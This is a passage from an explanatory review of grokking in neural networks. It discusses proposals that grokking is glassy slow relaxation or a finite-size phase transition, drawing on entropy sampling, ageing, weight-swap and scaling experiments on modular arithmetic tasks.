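The size of the networks also limits the conclusions. A diverging relaxation time is a property of very large systems, so testing for it requires networks of increasing size with a fixed ratio of weights to examples. Kerr Winter and Janssen did not run this test because it required too much computation. Their networks had fewer than 35,000 weights, and reducing each image to ten numbers removed much of the structure that distinguishes photographs from random data. ResNet-18 is the only network of practical size in these comparisons, and its runs ended too early to establish the final stage.

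### Grokking as slow relaxation

In grokking, a network fits its training examples almost perfectly while its accuracy on new ones stays low, then suddenly generalises after much more training. The standard task is modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 67, so the answer for 40 and 50 is 23. There are 4,489 possible pairs, and the network trains on some of them.

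Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, propose that the network first falls into a glassy state, because training lowers the loss too fast, and then relaxes slowly towards equilibrium. To find the equilibrium of a one-layer transformer, they estimated the entropy

$$S(L,A)=\log V(L,A),$$

where $V$ is the volume of weight space with training loss $L$ and test accuracy $A$. Most of this volume has a high loss, so ordinary sampling would rarely visit the states of interest. Their method keeps a running estimate of the entropy and pushes the network away from combinations of loss and accuracy that it has already visited.

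At low training loss, networks that generalise occupied the largest volume. There was no dip in entropy for the network to cross between the memorising and generalising states. Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order phase transition, whereas Noa Rubin and colleagues had argued that it is one in other networks. When Zhang's group fixed the weight norm (the length of the vector of all weights) at 30, grokking largely disappeared and training stayed close to the equilibrium curve.

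The missing dip does not rule out barriers in weight space, because $S$ counts together all networks with the same loss and test accuracy, even those that lie far apart. A total volume that grows steadily with test accuracy can still consist of regions separated by barriers.

An older explanation, by Ziming Liu and colleagues, attributes the delay to the weight norm, which weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights) slowly brings into a suitable range. This mechanism can produce two very different speeds without glassy behavior. The earlier two-weight loss with a penalty gives an example when $\lambda=0.001$ and training starts at $w_1=4$ and $w_2=1/4$, which fits the target exactly. A small error in the fit would halve in about 0.04 units of time, but the difference $w_1^2-w_2^2$ shrinks exactly as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so it takes about 350 units to halve.

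Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser called WanD, based on the same principle as their sampling method, as a counterexample to the weight-norm explanation. It generalised after about 2,000 steps, similar to AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay), but with almost no delay between training and test accuracy. The weight norm rose to about 175, so generalisation does not need a small norm, although weight decay may still control how quickly it happens in ordinary training. On a harder task, a mixture of WanD and AdamW was nearly three times as fast as AdamW, but test accuracy controlled the mixture, so the comparison is not fair.

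### Ageing and swaps in a grokking network

The 2025 proposal did not measure ageing, but the same group did in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), using the task $x^2+y$ modulo 67. They trained a network for a time $t_w$, copied it, and trained the copies further with tiny independent noise added to each, tracking the correlation between the copies' weights. Copies made at the start diverged a little, stayed at a constant correlation while the network memorised, and diverged further around the time it generalised. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) stayed almost identical for much longer.

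Chan and colleagues interpret this as two-step relaxation and ageing. But copies that descend into the same smooth valley also stay together, and small disturbances separate them less and less as they settle. The shape of the path fits a smooth valley better than a cage. Comparing path length with net displacement gives a dimension of 1 for straight motion and 2 for a random walk. A caged particle travels a long path with little net displacement, but the value measured during memorisation was close to 1, so the network moved slowly along an almost straight line.

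The straight path is also evidence against an earlier thermodynamic account. *How to explain grokking* (2024) treats the delay as a random walk from narrow ravines to wide valleys of zero loss. Because a random walk covers a distance proportional to the square root of time, grokking should take the square of the time needed for memorising. If memorising takes $10^3$ steps, for example, grokking should take $10^6$. Chan and colleagues trained on all examples at once, without batch noise, so a random walk may still occur in ordinary training.

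They also borrowed a trick from simulations of glasses, in which swapping particles of different sizes speeds up relaxation. Whenever the path became nearly straight, they swapped randomly chosen weights within a layer, about 1 per cent of them in the best setting. The network then generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for AdamW. Adding strong random noise to all the weights had a similar effect, so the result shows that disturbing the weights helps, but not what had been slowing generalisation.

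*The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), another paper from the group, complicates the claim that grokking ends in equilibrium. It compares a network trained with AdamW to one sampled from equilibrium, both with perfect test accuracy. After each network was made to memorise 500 additional examples with random labels, accuracy on the original task fell to about 75 per cent for the AdamW network and 95 per cent for the equilibrium one. Perfect test accuracy therefore does not show that a network has reached equilibrium. The main comparison used a fixed weight norm, which largely prevents grokking, so it does not directly describe networks that generalised after a long delay.

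### A transition or a slowdown

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, tested the competing idea of a phase transition by comparing systems of different size. They kept the transformer fixed and varied the modulus $p$ from 53 to 397 and the share of pairs used for training. Their order parameter $m$ is the logarithm of a ratio. It compares the variance of the network's internal representations along their five strongest directions with the variance along all the others. For every size and training share, they calculated

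$$U=1-\frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

over 50 random starts. At a phase transition, the curves of $U$ for different sizes should cross near one point.

The curves crossed near a training share of 0.39, or 0.42 in a finer set of measurements with larger $p$. The change in $m$ became steeper as $p$ grew, and the largest differences between random starts grew as a power of $p$ instead of levelling off. Bi and colleagues conclude that a transition explains this better than "generic slowdown alone". They could not determine the transition's order. At the largest sizes $U$ became negative, which suggests a jump, but the values of $m$ did not form the two separate groups that a jump should produce.

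Their analysis compares networks late in training, whereas the glass proposal concerns how they get there. The two questions overlap because every run ended after at most 40,000 steps. If the delay before grokking grows steeply as the training share falls, networks trained on less than a certain share will not generalise before the run ends, so the time limit alone creates a boundary. Extending the runs to 400,000 steps would help to distinguish the explanations, because the boundary should move to smaller training shares if slow relaxation sets it, but stay where it is if it marks a true transition.
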